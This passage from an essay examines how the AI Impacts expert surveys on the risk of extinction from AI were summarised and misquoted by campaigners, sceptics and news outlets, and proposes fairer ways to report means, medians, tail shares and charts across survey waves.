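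Grace also concedes in the FAQ that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading, because the phrase may bring to mind different causes from permanent disempowerment. The same problem applies to the talk, and even more to a post Harris used to promote it. According to Techdirt, he shared a picture of a crashed airplane with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

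Techdirt also objected that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey and that several of AI Impacts' funders were already worried about AI. A journal had by then published the 2016 survey, which had nearly identical questions, and the 2023 survey has since been published in a journal too. Grace responds that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it pays respondents so that more of them reply. Funders' views might influence which questions a survey includes, but they don't affect whether half of 162 people wrote 10% or more.

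The same article ends with a worse misquotation than the one it attacks. It dismisses as disinformation the claim that half of all AI researchers believe human extinction "is coming", but neither the talk nor the essay claimed that. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% thinks it 90% likely that it won't happen. On the 2022 long-run impact question, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more, but only 9% gave it 50% or more, so fewer than one in five of that 48% thought it at least as likely as not.

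### Do people pick the summary that suits them?

To some extent, people quote the summary that suits their aims. PauseAI wants people to worry, and for the 2023 survey it lists the three highest means and leaves out the lowest. But its list isn't consistent. For a survey of AI safety researchers, it gives medians of 20% and 30% and mentions that some answers were near 1% and others near 99%. It may have copied whatever figures were easiest to find.

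Harris and Raskin could have quoted a more frightening number, the mean of 20.5% among the 162 people behind their claim. Taken literally, their plane comparison allows a lower average, because if half of the engineers say 10% and the others say 0%, the average is 5%. They seem to have chosen the tail share because it is easy to picture, which is reasonable in a talk, but it leaves the audience to guess what the other half of the engineers think.

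Sceptics also choose which summary to quote. The raw count of 81 sounds small, but it depends on how many people the organisers asked. A campaigner could also quote a raw count and say that more than 1,200 researchers gave a probability of 10% or more on the extinction questions in 2023. Neither count means much without the number of people who answered.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the questions and reported that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. A median of 5% means that at least half did. On the long-run impact question, 58% gave 5% or more, and 38% gave 10% or more. "Half" and "5%" are both at the low end of what the survey found, which suits the headline, but a journalist with no opinion on the subject might have written the same sentence from the median alone.

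Carelessness explains the plain errors better than slanting the numbers to fit the story does. Gizmodo, IFLScience and Breezy Scroll were all writing about the danger of extinction, but their mistakes made the researchers look less worried or more united than they were. Deliberate slanting should have produced the opposite errors. These few articles can't show which kind of mistake is more common.

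A simple check for bias is whether an author would keep using a summary after it moved against their view. A campaigner who quoted the 48% from 2022 should have switched to 38% for 2023, and a sceptic who cites that fall should mention that the extinction means didn't change.

### Reporting two waves fairly

A news story has no room for twelve numbers, but it needs fewer than that if it sticks to one question. For the long-run impact question, something like this would do:

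In 2022, 559 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences gave a mean probability of 14% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction. In 2023, the survey covered six venues, and the mean among 2,704 researchers was 9%. The median was 5% in both years. The share who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to separate questions about extinction showed no such fall. In each year, about five in six of those invited did not reply.

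Each sentence gives the number of people who answered the question it reports, which would have prevented the confusion between 162 and 700. The mean and median appear together so a reader can see that a worried minority pulls the average up. The sentence about venues is included because a change in who was asked can look like a change of opinion.

A research paper or a survey organiser's own page has room for more detail. It should give the tail share at the same thresholds in every wave, worded as "at least", and include one low threshold and one high one. Thresholds of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% would cover most uses. It should also give the share of respondents who answered exactly zero, because zeros limit how a geometric mean can be used. For 2023, the organisers published neither that share nor the share who answered 50% or more.

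A chart of every answer, like the ones AI Impacts published for 2016 and 2022, would replace most of these numbers. Each respondent is a thin column, divided into five coloured bands showing how they split their 100 points. The columns are sorted by the probability given to "extremely bad", shown in black.

All of the summaries except the geometric mean are easy to find on the chart. The median is the height of the black band in the middle column. The tail share at 10% is the fraction of the chart's width where the band is at least 10 points high, and the zeros are the columns with no black. The mean is the fraction of the whole chart that is black, which for 2022 is 14%. The edge of the black area, turned on its side, is the exceedance curve. The chart also shows the other four answers each person gave, so a reader can tell a pessimist from someone who expects either a wonderful future or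 a terrible one.

AI Impacts cautions that, in the published charts, its software may have distorted the widths of some columns or left some out. The 2016 chart also seems to order tied answers slightly differently from the 2022 one. Answers below 5% are hard to tell apart, so a table of the lower thresholds would still be useful. Charts of waves of different sizes should have the same total width so that they can be compared, with the 2,704 columns for 2023 drawn narrower than the 559 for 2022.
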